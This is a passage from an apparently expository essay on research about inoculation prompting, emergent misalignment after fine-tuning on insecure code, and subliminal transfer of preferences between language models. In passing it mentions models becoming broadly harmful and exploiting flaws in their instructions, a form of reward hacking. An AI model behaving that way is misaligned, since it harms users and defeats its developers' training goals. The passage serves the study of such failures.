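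Tan and colleagues' most informative experiment used invented associations. They trained a small model to answer in Spanish when told "You are Bob" and in capitals when told "You are Alice". Then they fine-tuned it on Spanish answers in capitals, each preceded by "You are Bob". This was about as effective as the plain instruction had been at keeping the model from learning to speak Spanish in general. To a person who hadn't seen the earlier training, "You are Bob" has nothing to do with Spanish. It worked because of the meaning it had acquired in that training, which consisted in making the model's Spanish answers more probable.

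The explanation by training also predicts that "You are Alice" should work for capitals, but that prompt worked less well. Neither explanation makes clear why the word "malicious" protects a model better than "evil", or why a brief instruction about the security of its code can still make an inoculated model give harmful answers. Tan and colleagues call some of these results mysterious.

Wichers and colleagues, working at the same time, found that inoculation let small open models learn new abilities without becoming less aligned. Tan and colleagues tested inoculation only in training on fixed examples, but they cite another group that used a similar method in reinforcement learning and found that it made models less likely to exploit flaws in their instructions.

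### Rival explanations or one cause at two levels

The two explanations of subliminal learning made conflicting predictions. The noise experiment and the weak transfer between different models both favoured the explanation in terms of training. But it was the better explanation only of how the preference passes between models. Predicting which animal preferences would transfer required testing how each vector affected a model's answers.

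For emergent misalignment, the evidence fits both explanations, and they could easily be describing one cause at two levels. Holding the villain features fixed during fine-tuning could distinguish them. If the model then learned to write insecure code but otherwise behaved well, those features would explain why the broad solution is easy. If it still became harmful in general, broad solutions must be easier for a reason unrelated to those features.

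For inoculation, the Bob experiment suggests that the two explanations are nearly the same. An instruction means "speak Spanish" to a model if it makes Spanish answers more probable, and that higher probability also weakens the gradient. An experimenter could look for a difference by searching for a string of gibberish that raises the probability of insecure code as much as the word "malicious" does. If the gibberish protected the model equally well, the probabilities would be enough to explain inoculation. If it didn't, something about malice would matter beyond its effect on the probability of the code.

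Even if the gibberish worked, the two explanations would be useful for different things. Tan and colleagues thought of "malicious" because they knew what insecure code suggests about its author. They could have calculated how much each of a thousand sentences lowered the loss, but they would still have had to decide which habit to prevent. They used the same answers in capitalised Spanish whether they wanted a model that spoke Spanish or one that wrote in capitals.
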